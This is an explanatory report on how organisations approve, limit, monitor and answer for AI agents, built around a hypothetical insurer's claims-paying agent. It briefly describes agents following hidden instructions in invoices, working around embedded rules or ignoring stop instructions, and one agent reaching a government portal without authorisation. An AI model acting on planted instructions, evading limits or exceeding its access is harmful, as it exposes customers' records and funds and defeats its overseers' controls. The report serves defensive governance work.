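In October 2025, KPMG surveyed 310 security leaders, only 13% of them CISOs, at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more. Forty-two per cent had difficulty demonstrating the return on security spending. Their most common measures of success were the number of incidents, the rate at which they fix vulnerabilities, and the average time to detect an attack. KPMG thinks these measures often mean little to non-technical boards. It recommends a few others, including "dwell time" (how long an attacker stays in the system) and "patching cadence", but a board might find these just as technical.

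Of the respondents, 49% used formal methods such as FAIR to express risk in financial and operational terms, and 42% struggled to show a return. These figures don't show whether the methods help, because the two groups could be largely the same people or entirely different ones.

### What the IANS and Artico Search survey found

IANS, which advises security teams, and Artico Search, which recruits security executives, asked 113 CISOs more directly about their leaders in April and May 2026. The CISOs came from a range of industries, revenue bands and company types. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* that CISOs with immature AI security programmes gave the AI risk they face today an average score of 7.8 out of 10, while those with mature programmes gave it 3.7.

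The survey also covered confidence about managing AI risk over the next 24 months. The optimists and the pessimists described their companies very differently:

| What the CISO reported | Optimists | Pessimists | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% | 32 |
| The company has clearly defined who owns AI governance | 74% | 40% | 34 |
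| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% | 31 |
| The security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% | 32 |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% | 32 |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even in a small survey. If the 113 CISOs were split evenly between optimists and pessimists, the gap in leaders' understanding would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

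The causes of the gaps are less clear. IANS's *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026) makes two causal claims in its title, but the survey measured risk as CISOs perceived it at one point in time. A mature programme may actually reduce risk, but CISOs may also rate the remaining risk as low because they think well of a programme that is largely their own work.

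The figure on leaders' understanding also depends on CISOs' opinions of their bosses. A CISO whose chief executive has just approved a bigger budget will probably conclude that the executive understands AI risk. One whose budget request was rejected may conclude the opposite, even if the executive understood the request and had a better use for the money. The 32-point gap may therefore partly measure whether leaders agree with the CISO, and may partly result from support the CISO already has.

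The five gaps are also almost the same size, possibly because generally optimistic respondents gave positive answers to every question. If so, the CISOs who rated today's AI risk as low should also have been more confident about managing it later. But Nick Kakolowski, a research director at IANS, told Lagonsin that how organisations feel about AI risk today "has little bearing" on their confidence about managing it later.

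Steve Martano of Artico Search contrasts the survey with research based on vendors' views because all its answers came from CISOs. This removes vendors' bias, but CISOs have their own reasons to favour larger teams and control of the budget, and Artico Search, as a recruitment firm, benefits when companies hire.

None of these figures compares organisations that use a shared framework with organisations that don't. A framework might make ownership clear, but a one-page memo can do that too. The surveys by KPMG, Deloitte and the World Economic Forum don't isolate the effect of a framework either. A study could do so by introducing a common risk register and appetite statement in some divisions of a large company but not others. Before and after, researchers would ask each division's security lead and business owner separately to rate the same proposed AI systems and state the largest loss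 they would accept. If their answers moved closer together only in the divisions with the framework, that would be good evidence that it helps.

However, the 2023 edition of SP 800-221 notes that agencies' risk assessments differ significantly even where guidance exists, including NIST's own. NIST gives no figures, but it has little reason to understate the success of its own guidance. The two assessors in Huang and colleagues' study also often disagreed, although they had the same scoring rules.

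### Can shared words hide a disagreement?

A sceptic could go further and argue that a common vocabulary makes some disagreements harder to see. The insurer's board has said it will accept no leak of medical records, but even after the insurer restricts the three accounts, the chance of a leak is about 1.6% a year. The CISO may think the board's statement forbids the systems, while the head of claims may think it calls for reasonable care, since the insurer already takes some risk by storing and emailing medical records. Because both executives support the statement, they may not notice that they read it differently until one of them acts on it.

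One of NIST's examples has this problem. A university has "no appetite" for losing sensitive data, but it tolerates the loss or theft of up to 10% of students' laptops, provided that it prohibits storing sensitive data on them. Some students may break that rule. If students lose 100 laptops and 2% of them contain sensitive files, the university should expect two losses of sensitive data, despite having no appetite for any.

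The 2023 edition also lets senior risk officials add their own judgement of likelihood and impact to the figures they receive. They might reduce the claims agent's 10% to 3%, perhaps because they know more about the company's other defences, or because they want to deploy the agent. NIST expects the risk profile to note such changes. Without that note, the CISO and the board could each believe that the other accepts their figure.

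The best reply is that a framework can be useful even if people still disagree, because it can make them write down a limit that someone can check. If the insurer's board replaced "no leak" with "no more than a 1% chance a year", everyone would see that 1.6% is too high. The board could then pay for another control, raise the limit or refuse the systems. The dispute would happen before the launch and include the people with the authority to settle it.

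That reply works only if leaders will name a number, and many may not. A board that writes down an acceptable chance of leaking medical records may have to defend it later to a court or a newspaper. "Low appetite" is safer to write, but the CISO and the head of claims can both cite it to support opposite decisions.

Leaders can sometimes avoid the problem by agreeing on a control instead of an acceptable loss. In another of NIST's examples, a healthcare provider's board has a "low risk appetite" for weak access control. Its risk tolerance requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code, on every critical healthcare application. An auditor can check that, and nobody has to say how many stolen records would be acceptable. The insurer's executives could agree that the claims agent's account may open only the policy named in the claim, even if they never agree about the 1.6%.

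## How is the decision to deploy made?

Even if the insurer's executives agree that the claims agent should open only the policy named in a claim, someone still has to build that limit, check that it works and decide whether the agent can go live. The process usually starts with a written request. Reviewers use it to assign the system to a risk tier, which determines how much review and control the system needs. The reviewers then set conditions, the project team runs a trial, and someone with authority signs off. After launch, the insurer monitors the agent and withdraws it if it breaches stated limits.

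### The request

The head of claims has to describe the agent precisely enough for the CISO to assess it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has published a framework that suggests what to write down. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the points a bank may document before deployment. Applied to the claims agent, they might read:

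- **Designed to do:** read claims emails, look up policies and pay small claims
- **Not designed to do:** assess injury claims or change a customer's bank details
- **Who or what can start it:** an email arriving in the claims inbox
- **Data and systems:** the inbox, the payment system and the one policy named in the claim
- **Possible actions:** pay up to $500 to the bank account on file, and send a reply
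- **When a person steps in:** for any other payment, or when someone suspends the agent

The second point is easy to leave out, but without it, another manager could add injury claims next year and treat the expanded system as the one the insurer has already approved.

Alexander D. Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, advises banks to start by documenting what their AI tools may do, what customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down, according to PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026). He thinks this matters most where agents can change account records or carry out transactions.

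### Why sort requests into tiers?

Suppose the insurer has forty requests, and a committee that meets monthly can properly examine six per meeting. The last request would wait seven months. If thirty are low-risk tools that a security manager can approve alone, the committee can finish the other ten in two meetings.

Long waits for approval also create security risks. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing and AI services, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for a report called *Reimagine 2026*. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a number of these organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes. When a two-week experiment waits a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. AWS benefits when companies approve AI projects quickly, but delays plausibly encourage shadow AI, as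 refusals do.

Rafael Cavalcanti, an interviewee and chief data officer of the Brazilian bank Bradesco, built a classification tree with three questions: does the use involve personal data, does it run live or in batches, and must a person stay in the loop? Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. If each question has two possible answers, there are only eight combinations, so a project team could find its risk level in minutes.

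However, the three questions don't directly cover what a system can do. A chatbot that tells customers when their policies expire and an agent that pays their claims could both use personal data, run live and work without a person. Both would then get the same level, although only the agent can send money to a fraudster.

### The bank regulator's framework

The framework from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) bases risk on consequences. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced the framework to support examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, in line with the September executive order.

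The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. Most of the framework's suggestions say what a bank "may" or "could" do. It could still influence banks, because a bank that knows what examiners may ask has a reason to prepare answers. Examiners are supposed to adapt their questions to the bank's size and the importance of the particular use, so a small bank with one chatbot shouldn't have to answer all of them.

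The framework also fills a gap in federal guidance. In April 2026, the OCC and the Federal Reserve replaced their guidance on managing the risk of models, such as those that score loan applications. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the new guidance as excluding generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's credit-scoring model therefore falls under the April guidance, while the November framework is more relevant to its agents. In the April bulletin, the OCC (2026) also said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

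The November framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. Some components, such as cybersecurity, appear under more than one pillar.

| Pillar | What it covers | A question an examiner might ask about an agent that moves customers' money |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may take | Can it open new accounts, or only transfer money between existing ones? |
| Risk | The consequences if its output or action is wrong | Can the bank recover a mistaken transfer? |
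| Control | Measures against unauthorised or unsafe actions | What stops a transfer that exceeds the limit? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Who gets the alert at 3 a.m.? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | How do customers move money while the agent is off? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls keep working | When did someone last test the limit? |

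Under the framework, examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for it, which could save banks some paperwork. If an AI agent sends money to the wrong person, the bank can record that as an operational risk, as it would if an employee had done it. According to Morrison Foerster, a board can still set a risk appetite for AI under the framework.

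The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. It expects to update the framework regularly.

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026.

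### Placing two systems in tiers

The OCC's framework ends with an illustrative tiering method and tier definitions. Its central principle is that a bank may classify a system by its possible consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

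Morrison Foerster lists nine factors from the framework that a bank could consider when classifying a system. Here they are applied to two invented systems, with made-up scores from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). One is a simple program that moves money out of customers' savings accounts to cover bills. The other is an advanced language model, rented from a vendor, that drafts internal memos.

| Factor | Payment program | Drafting model |
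|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | 3 | 1 |
| Difficulty of reversing it | 3 | 1 |
| Customer and financial impact | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of the data | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of explaining its output | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertainty about its origin | 1 | 3 |
| Scope of its permissions | 2 | 3 |
| Links with other systems | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 19 |

The payment program is clearly riskier than the drafting model, even though their total scores are equal. It can empty a savings account before anyone notices, whereas an employee reads every memo the drafting model writes before using it. On the first four factors, which are closest to the OCC's principle, the payment program scores 12 and the drafting model 4. A bank that follows the principle would put the program in a high tier and the model in a low one. The model would still need some controls, because it can read many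 confidential documents and its vendor may store them.

The insurer could write its own tiers on the same principle:

| Tier | Typical system | Who approves it | Required before launch | Required afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Drafts or summarises for employees | A security manager | A vendor contract that protects data, and rules for staff | A yearly check |
| Medium | Answers customers, or recommends actions that an employee approves | The CISO and the business owner | The same, plus hostile testing, activity logs and a trial | A review every three months |
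| High | Moves money or changes records without approval of each action | A committee | The same, plus limits enforced outside the model, a tested shutdown and written risk acceptance | Continuous monitoring, and new tests whenever the model changes |

The claims agent belongs in the high tier. If an employee approved every payment, the agent would move to the medium tier, which gives the head of claims a reason to promise more human review than the department will carry out. If that review becomes a formality, the agent will still have medium-tier controls but will pose nearly as much risk as a high-tier system. The insurer could avoid this by basing the tier on what the agent's account can do, and counting human approval only when it estimates the residual risk.

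A tier can also become outdated after launch. If someone connects the drafting model to outgoing email, it can send confidential text to strangers. The OCC's framework therefore suggests reassessing a system after any material change.

### Setting the conditions

A single reviewer is faster than a committee and can't blame anyone else for a bad decision. A committee is more likely to include someone who notices, for example, that the agent's vendor stores customer data in another country. For a high-tier system, a committee is probably worth the wait if it has a deadline and its members read the request in advance.

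Whoever reviews the request should write conditions that someone can check. "Appropriate access controls" leaves the project team to decide what is appropriate. A better condition is "The agent's account can't open any policy except the one named in the claim", because a tester can try to open another policy.

Some conditions concern the data rather than the model. In the AWS interviews, organisations that used AI on salary data, staffing decisions or personal messages removed identifying details first. At Houston Methodist's main campus, a doctor assumed that an AI project meant the hospital's leaders were reading his messages. They weren't, but Markovic reports that it took a year of experience with the system for staff to trust that it would find patterns across the organisation and leave personal content alone. A CISO could approve such a project on technical grounds, and it could still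 fail because employees don't trust the safeguards.

The insurer should also ask what new data the system creates. The OCC's framework includes prompts, outputs and logs in data governance. If a customer asks the insurer to delete a medical record, a copy may remain in the claims agent's log.

### Guidance written for agents

CISOs have begun to write their own guidance on these conditions. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) reports that more than 30 of them met weekly in early 2026 through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership group for security leaders, and produced a toolkit. It covers governance models, security controls, agent monitoring and operational risk management. The article appeared in SC Media, which belongs to the company that published the toolkit, and it includes no results from organisations that have used the toolkit. The toolkit's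 main advantage is that its writers have to run such controls themselves. Its scope suggests that CISOs see agents as an operational problem that continues after approval.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies published guidance titled *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026.

### Which permissions should an agent have?

In the OCC's framework, a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, the places where an attacker could get in.

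Even read-only access can be dangerous. In an open letter to suppliers in April 2025, Patrick Opet, the CISO of JPMorgan Chase, gave the example of an AI service that organises people's calendars and connects directly to corporate email. The service may have a "read-only" role, but an attacker who compromised it would gain access to confidential data and internal communications.

For each action, the insurer can choose between letting the agent act alone, requiring approval and withholding the permission altogether:

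| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open the policy named in the claim | Agent acts alone | It can't do its job otherwise |
| Open any other policy | No permission | A hidden instruction could expose other customers' records |
| Acknowledge a claim with a standard letter | Agent acts alone | A mistake is cheap to correct |
| Pay up to $500 to the account on file | Agent acts alone | The possible loss is small |
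| Pay more, or pay a different account | Employee approves | Fraudsters want exactly this |
| Change a customer's bank details | No permission | It would defeat the check on the account |

The insurer should enforce these settings outside the model, as with the $500 limit. AWS gives the same advice because agents can "misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

Each limit also has drawbacks. An agent that sees one policy at a time can't detect that a repair shop has sent the same invoice for six customers. Instead of giving it access to every policy, the insurer could more safely use a separate program that compares invoices and tells the agent only whether it has found a duplicate. That program costs money to build and will catch only the patterns its programmers thought of, while an agent with broad access might catch others.

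### When should a person approve an action?

The OCC's framework distinguishes a "human in the loop", who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. According to Morrison Foerster, the right level of human oversight can depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, how many actions it takes and whether they are reversible.

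The number of actions largely determines the cost. Suppose the insurer handles 60,000 claims a year, an employee needs four minutes to check a payment, and an hour of that employee's time costs $45:

| What employees approve | Payments checked per year | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 60,000 | 4,000 | $180,000 |
| Only payments above $500 (30% of claims) | 18,000 | 1,200 | $54,000 |

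Checking every payment would use up a fifth of the $900,000 a year that the agent saves in handling costs, and a customer who claims on Friday night would have to wait until Monday. The insurer could cut the cost by allowing only fifteen seconds per payment, but an employee could then do little more than click "approve".

For the other 42,000 payments, a person is on the loop at most, so protection depends on how quickly someone can notice a problem and stop the agent. If a gang sends 1,000 false claims overnight and each one gets $500, the insurer loses $500,000 before the office opens. The $500 limit doesn't prevent this, because every payment is within it. A second limit of $5,000 an hour on the total of all automatic payments would keep the loss to at most $20,000 if the monitoring team needed four hours to respond.

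An hourly limit would rarely delay payments on an ordinary day, since 42,000 automatic payments a year, at an average of $250 each, come to about $1,200 an hour. But after a hailstorm, hundreds of genuine claims might arrive at once and have to wait when customers most need the money. The insurer could let a manager raise the limit for a day, as long as the agent can't raise it itself.

Another option is to make an action easier to reverse. If the payment system held each payment for 24 hours, employees could cancel a payment during that time and wouldn't have to approve every one. Customers would wait three days for their money instead of two, still much less than the nine days they waited before the agent was introduced.

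### The limited trial

AWS advises organisations to start with human approval, extend an agent's autonomy after it proves reliable, and keep the option of reducing it again. It compares this to "probation for a new hire". The comparison is useful, but the vendor can replace the agent's model overnight, so the agent's past reliability may be a poorer guide to its future behaviour than an employee's would be.

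A trial with fifty customers, in which an employee confirms each payment, can reveal common problems, such as an agent that misreads handwritten invoices. But even if the agent handles fifty claims without a mistake, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, or about 2,400 mistakes a year over 42,000 automatic payments. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the insurer would need about 600 claims without an error.

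The insurer should also find out how often its employees make the same mistakes. If they get 2% of payments wrong, an agent that gets 1% wrong is an improvement, and demanding a perfect trial would keep the worse process in place.

Testing the agent with fifty honest customers will show almost nothing about fraud, so the testers have to send hostile invoices during the same six weeks. The team should also write down, before the trial starts, what result would end it. Otherwise, the head of claims can call three errors in fifty "teething problems", and the CISO can call them proof that the agent is unsafe.

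### Sign-off, monitoring and withdrawal

The sign-off should record the model's version and permissions, the conditions of approval, the residual risk and the date the approval expires. An employee who finds that the agent can now open every policy can then check whether someone approved the change.

The OCC's framework suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An average can hide these events. If the agent handles 59,999 claims correctly and emails one customer's medical file to a stranger, its accuracy is excellent even though the insurer has a serious privacy breach.

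The insurer can decide in advance what will make it suspend the agent:

- fraud losses above $4,000 in a month
- any disclosure of one customer's records to another
- a new version of the model that nobody has tested
- a failure of the activity log, since nobody could then reconstruct what the agent did

The person on duty needs the authority to act on this list without calling a meeting. The most dependable way to stop the agent is to disable its account in the payment system and database, because the model might not follow an instruction to stop. If the team withdraws the agent permanently, it also has to revoke the credentials held by the agent's connectors.

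An organization can realistically suspend a system only if someone else can do the work. For more consequential or autonomous systems, the OCC's framework suggests that banks document and test how they would contain a failure, suspend the system and continue without it. If the insurer has reassigned all its claims handlers, managers will be reluctant to switch off the agent because doing so will stop payments to every customer. Keeping a few trained handlers would reduce the agent's savings, so the insurer should include their cost in the original request.

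The same part of the framework covers outside agents, such as a customer's AI assistant, that use a bank's channels. An insurer that withdraws its own agent could still receive hundreds of claims from other people's agents.

### Three documented decisions

The US House of Representatives approved one AI tool with conditions and blocked another, then reversed that block. In June 2023, its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, allowed offices to use the paid version of ChatGPT but no other chatbot, Axios reported. Staff could use it only for research and evaluation, had to turn on its privacy settings and couldn't enter sensitive data.

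In March 2024, Axios reported that Szpindor had ruled out Microsoft's Copilot and that the House would remove it from its Windows devices and block it. The House's Office of Cybersecurity had found a risk that Copilot would leak House data to cloud services the House hadn't approved. The decision applied to the commercial version, and Microsoft was already planning tools for government customers.

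The House changed course in September 2025, when Speaker Mike Johnson announced that members and staff would get Copilot. As many as 6,000 staff were to receive one-year licences, with what the House described as heightened legal and data protections. The House had originally objected to where its data would go, and a version with different terms could meet that objection. But "heightened" is too vague for outsiders to tell whether the new protections were sufficient.

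JPMorgan Chase restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. Instead of lifting the restriction, it later gave employees similar technology through its own portal, LLM Suite, which let the bank control how they reached the models and what happened to the data. CNBC reported in August 2024 that more than 60,000 employees had access to the portal, which ran on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, explained that the bank didn't want its data used to train the models.

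Samsung stopped allowing generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks because engineers had uploaded sensitive source code to ChatGPT, Bloomberg reported in May 2023. The company was concerned that it couldn't easily retrieve or delete data stored on other companies' servers. It said the ban was temporary while it prepared a secure way to use such tools.

In all three cases, the main concern was that employees would send confidential data to an outside company. A better contract or a private version of the tool can largely solve that problem. Neither would be enough for the claims agent, which could still follow a hidden instruction in an invoice even if it ran entirely on the insurer's own servers.

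## Who answers for the decision?

Suppose the insurer approves the claims agent, and four months later the agent emails a customer's medical records to a fraudster. The board will ask why the controls didn't stop the email and who thought the risk was worth taking. The customer's lawyer will ask who has to pay. Each question may lead to a different person or company.

### Three kinds of responsibility

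Many people share the daily work of running the controls. At the insurer, a database administrator restricts the agent's account, the payments team enforces the $500 limit, and the CISO's staff respond to alerts. If the administrator gives the account access to every policy while fixing another problem, the administrator and the CISO have to explain it.

The executive who accepted the residual risk has to explain why the company went ahead, given what it knew at the time. An executive can decide well and still have an incident. If a hundred insurers each sensibly accept a 2% yearly chance of a leak, about two will have a leak in the first year.

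Courts and regulators decide legal liability, and a company's internal arrangements don't bind them. The head of claims can accept a risk on behalf of the insurer, but not on behalf of a customer or a stranger. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an AI agent researching public spending on medicines got unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare statistics portal. The Australian government had not accepted that risk, even if someone else had signed a risk acceptance for the agent.

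A recorded risk acceptance is useful for all three kinds of responsibility. The people who run the controls can see what they have to maintain, such as an account that opens only one policy. The executive can show which estimate they saw, who advised against the launch and when the approval was due to expire. Without the record, people may blame the CISO for a decision the head of claims made, because a leak looks like a security failure. In court, the record is evidence of what the company knew.

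That evidence can also hurt the company. The insurer's team estimated a 10% yearly chance of a $3 million leak if the agent's account could read every policy, and $40,000 as the cost of restricting the account. In a 1947 case, the US judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

$40,000 < 10% × $3,000,000 = $300,000

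Courts don't apply this formula mechanically, and they would look at the customers' losses, which may differ from the insurer's own $3 million. Still, an insurer that recorded these figures and launched the agent with full access would have given the lawyer much of the evidence needed. The lawyer would have a harder case if the insurer had paid for the restriction and recorded the 1% chance that remained.

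The record is also of little use if nobody can connect an incident to the system the record covers. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), a contributor article that draws on vendors' surveys, reports that only 26% of 300 enterprise leaders were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The article also cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note that compiles vendor-sponsored surveys, in which 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for agents. If the claims agent shares an account with two other programs, the log may show that the account opened a medical file without showing which program did it. The note recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a named owner and a business purpose.

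### What CISOs fear

In Splunk's survey of 650 CISOs, 78% were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. The question covered incidents of every kind, not just those involving AI. Among concerns about AI agents, potential legal liability for an agent's actions ranked third, behind the effects of false output and a lack of human oversight, Channel Dive reports.

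Trellix, another security vendor, published a survey in October 2026 of 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Sixty-nine per cent worried about their own liability, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, and 74% said their board didn't clearly understand the risk. An insider incident involves someone or something with legitimate access, and 78% included AI agents and machine identities in their definition.

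Trellix's figures are closer to the claims agent's case than Splunk's are, but they still cover systems other than agents. AI or other autonomous systems accounted for an average of 28% of insider incidents, while employees and other trusted users accounted for the rest, mostly through carelessness. At 95% of the companies, at least one incident in the past year was linked to an autonomous system of this kind. Pogorelec points out that the 95% figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

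The two surveys used different questions and samples, so their figures of 78% and 69% don't show that fear fell. Both vendors also benefit if CISOs feel exposed, because worried CISOs are more likely to buy security software. But the worry is understandable. Stojan cites a 2026 benchmark of 662 CISOs in which 64% reported to IT leadership, so many CISOs expect to answer for systems that their own boss wants to launch.

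### The cases against Uber's and SolarWinds' security chiefs

Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017. When he arrived, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber's data security because of a breach in 2014. He testified to the FTC under oath in November 2016. Ten days later he learned that hackers had broken in again in the same way and had taken records of about 57 million users and drivers.

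Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme that rewards researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they hadn't taken any data. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* describes how he kept the breach from the FTC and Uber's general counsel, and later lied about it to the new chief executive.

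A jury convicted Uber's former security chief in October 2022 of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) describes the case as probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a data breach, and reports that it divided the profession.

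Sullivan appealed, arguing in part that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC about the breach. In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected his appeal without needing to settle that point. Uber had a duty to disclose, and the court saw no realistic way that the jury could have convicted Sullivan without also finding that he had caused Uber to violate it. A CISO therefore can't count on the defence that disclosure was the company's job.

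The court also held that the non-disclosure agreement couldn't authorise the hackers' access after the fact. A risk acceptance is a different kind of document, but a CISO would be unwise to expect much protection from one the company writes after an incident. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the conviction on 29 June (*Order List*, 2026), which leaves it in place without endorsing the appeals court's reasoning.

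The jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach from investigators, and neither charge covered poor security. If the claims agent leaked medical records, a CISO who had approved it after an honest assessment and then reported the leak would be in a very different position from Sullivan's. Paying the fraudster for silence while a regulator was asking about the agent would put a CISO in much the same position as Sullivan.

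The SolarWinds case came closer to what CISOs fear. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks, and in 2020 it emerged that attackers had used its updates to break into many of its customers. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, sued the company and its CISO, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. The SEC disputed, among other statements, the company's claim to follow NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

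A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest on 20 November 2025 "with prejudice", so it can't bring the same case again. However, the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the decision to the agency's discretion and adds that it doesn't necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case. No court found Brown liable, but he spent two years as a defendant, and other CISOs can't assume the SEC would drop a case against them. Splunk's researchers finished the survey behind the 78% figure in August 2025, while the case was still open.

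Neither case involved an AI deployment. Pogorelec and Stojan both wrote about accountability for agents in autumn 2026, and neither cites a CISO whom a court or regulator had held liable for approving one. They may have missed a case, but probably not a prominent one.

### When a voluntary framework gains legal force

A company can bind itself to a voluntary framework. If the insurer promises in a contract with a hospital group to follow NIST's AI RMF, the hospital group can sue it for breaking that promise. A false public claim to follow a framework can also lead to a lawsuit, as the SEC's complaint against SolarWinds shows.

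The European Union's AI Act makes security a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit, and risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. A bank's credit-scoring model is a clear example. An agent that only pays small insurance claims probably falls outside the insurance category.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the text of the duty. Providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed under their own name, must design high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. The systems have to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the measures must deal with:

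- poisoning of training data
- poisoning of pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The list doesn't name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a document is plainly an attempt to alter a system's output.

The Act is less clear about how much security is enough. It calls for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and a bank and a regulator could disagree about whether measures that let 15% of attacks succeed are appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provision.

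European standards are meant to set out in detail how providers can comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026). Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must prove compliance another way. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a particular model satisfies Article 15.

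These standards weren't ready in time. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed them. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Duties now start |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
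| Systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Systems lawfully on the market before the deadline do not have to meet the new duties until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from rebuilding every old model at once. It also gives providers a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the system more secure.

Some US states have instead treated the use of a framework as a defence. As enacted in 2025, Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's AI RMF profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. The defence applies to violations of that Act, which the state's attorney general enforces, so it wouldn't help the insurer against a customer who sued over leaked medical records. Colorado's 2024 AI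 law named ISO/IEC 42001 as well as NIST's framework, but the legislature postponed it before it took effect. States revise these laws often, so a company should read the current text before relying on one.

### Does liability make executives more careful?

The argument for liability is that it shifts some of the cost of a leak from customers to the company whose managers accepted the risk. Personal liability goes further, because an executive can't pass it on to shareholders. It may also strengthen a CISO's position, since a chief executive can't easily ignore a CISO's refusal to sign off.

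The main argument against personal liability is that it gives CISOs another reason to refuse useful systems. Suppose the agent, with its account restricted, would save the insurer $900,000 a year and add $30,000 a year in expected losses from leaks. The insurer should approve it, because it would come out $870,000 a year ahead. But if the CISO sees a 1% chance of a $500,000 legal bill, approving the agent has an expected personal cost of $5,000 and no personal benefit, so refusing is safer for the CISO.

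Liability can also affect what CISOs write down. While the SolarWinds case was open, industry leaders feared that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting vulnerabilities, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. For example, a frightened CISO might write forty pages on the procedures the team followed but not estimate the chance of a leak, and the board would then approve the agent without the number it most needed.

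Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* reports that personal exposure is influencing how security leaders approach risk, documentation and communication with boards. This could mean that CISOs are becoming more careful or more defensive, since either would lead them to write more to the board. Finding out which would require reading the documents to see whether they had become more specific or more vague.

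Who answers for the decision probably depends on what the law punishes. Sullivan's conviction gives CISOs a reason to report breaches and tell investigators the truth, and an honest CISO loses little by complying. Punishing an honest misjudgement about an AI agent would be harder to justify while experts still disagree about how likely the attacks are. A company can make the same distinction by agreeing to pay a CISO's legal costs for good-faith decisions but not for deception. It can also have the head of claims, who gains from the agent, sign the risk acceptance, which gives that executive a reason to read the CISO's estimate before launching it.

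## How far does practice fall short of the frameworks?

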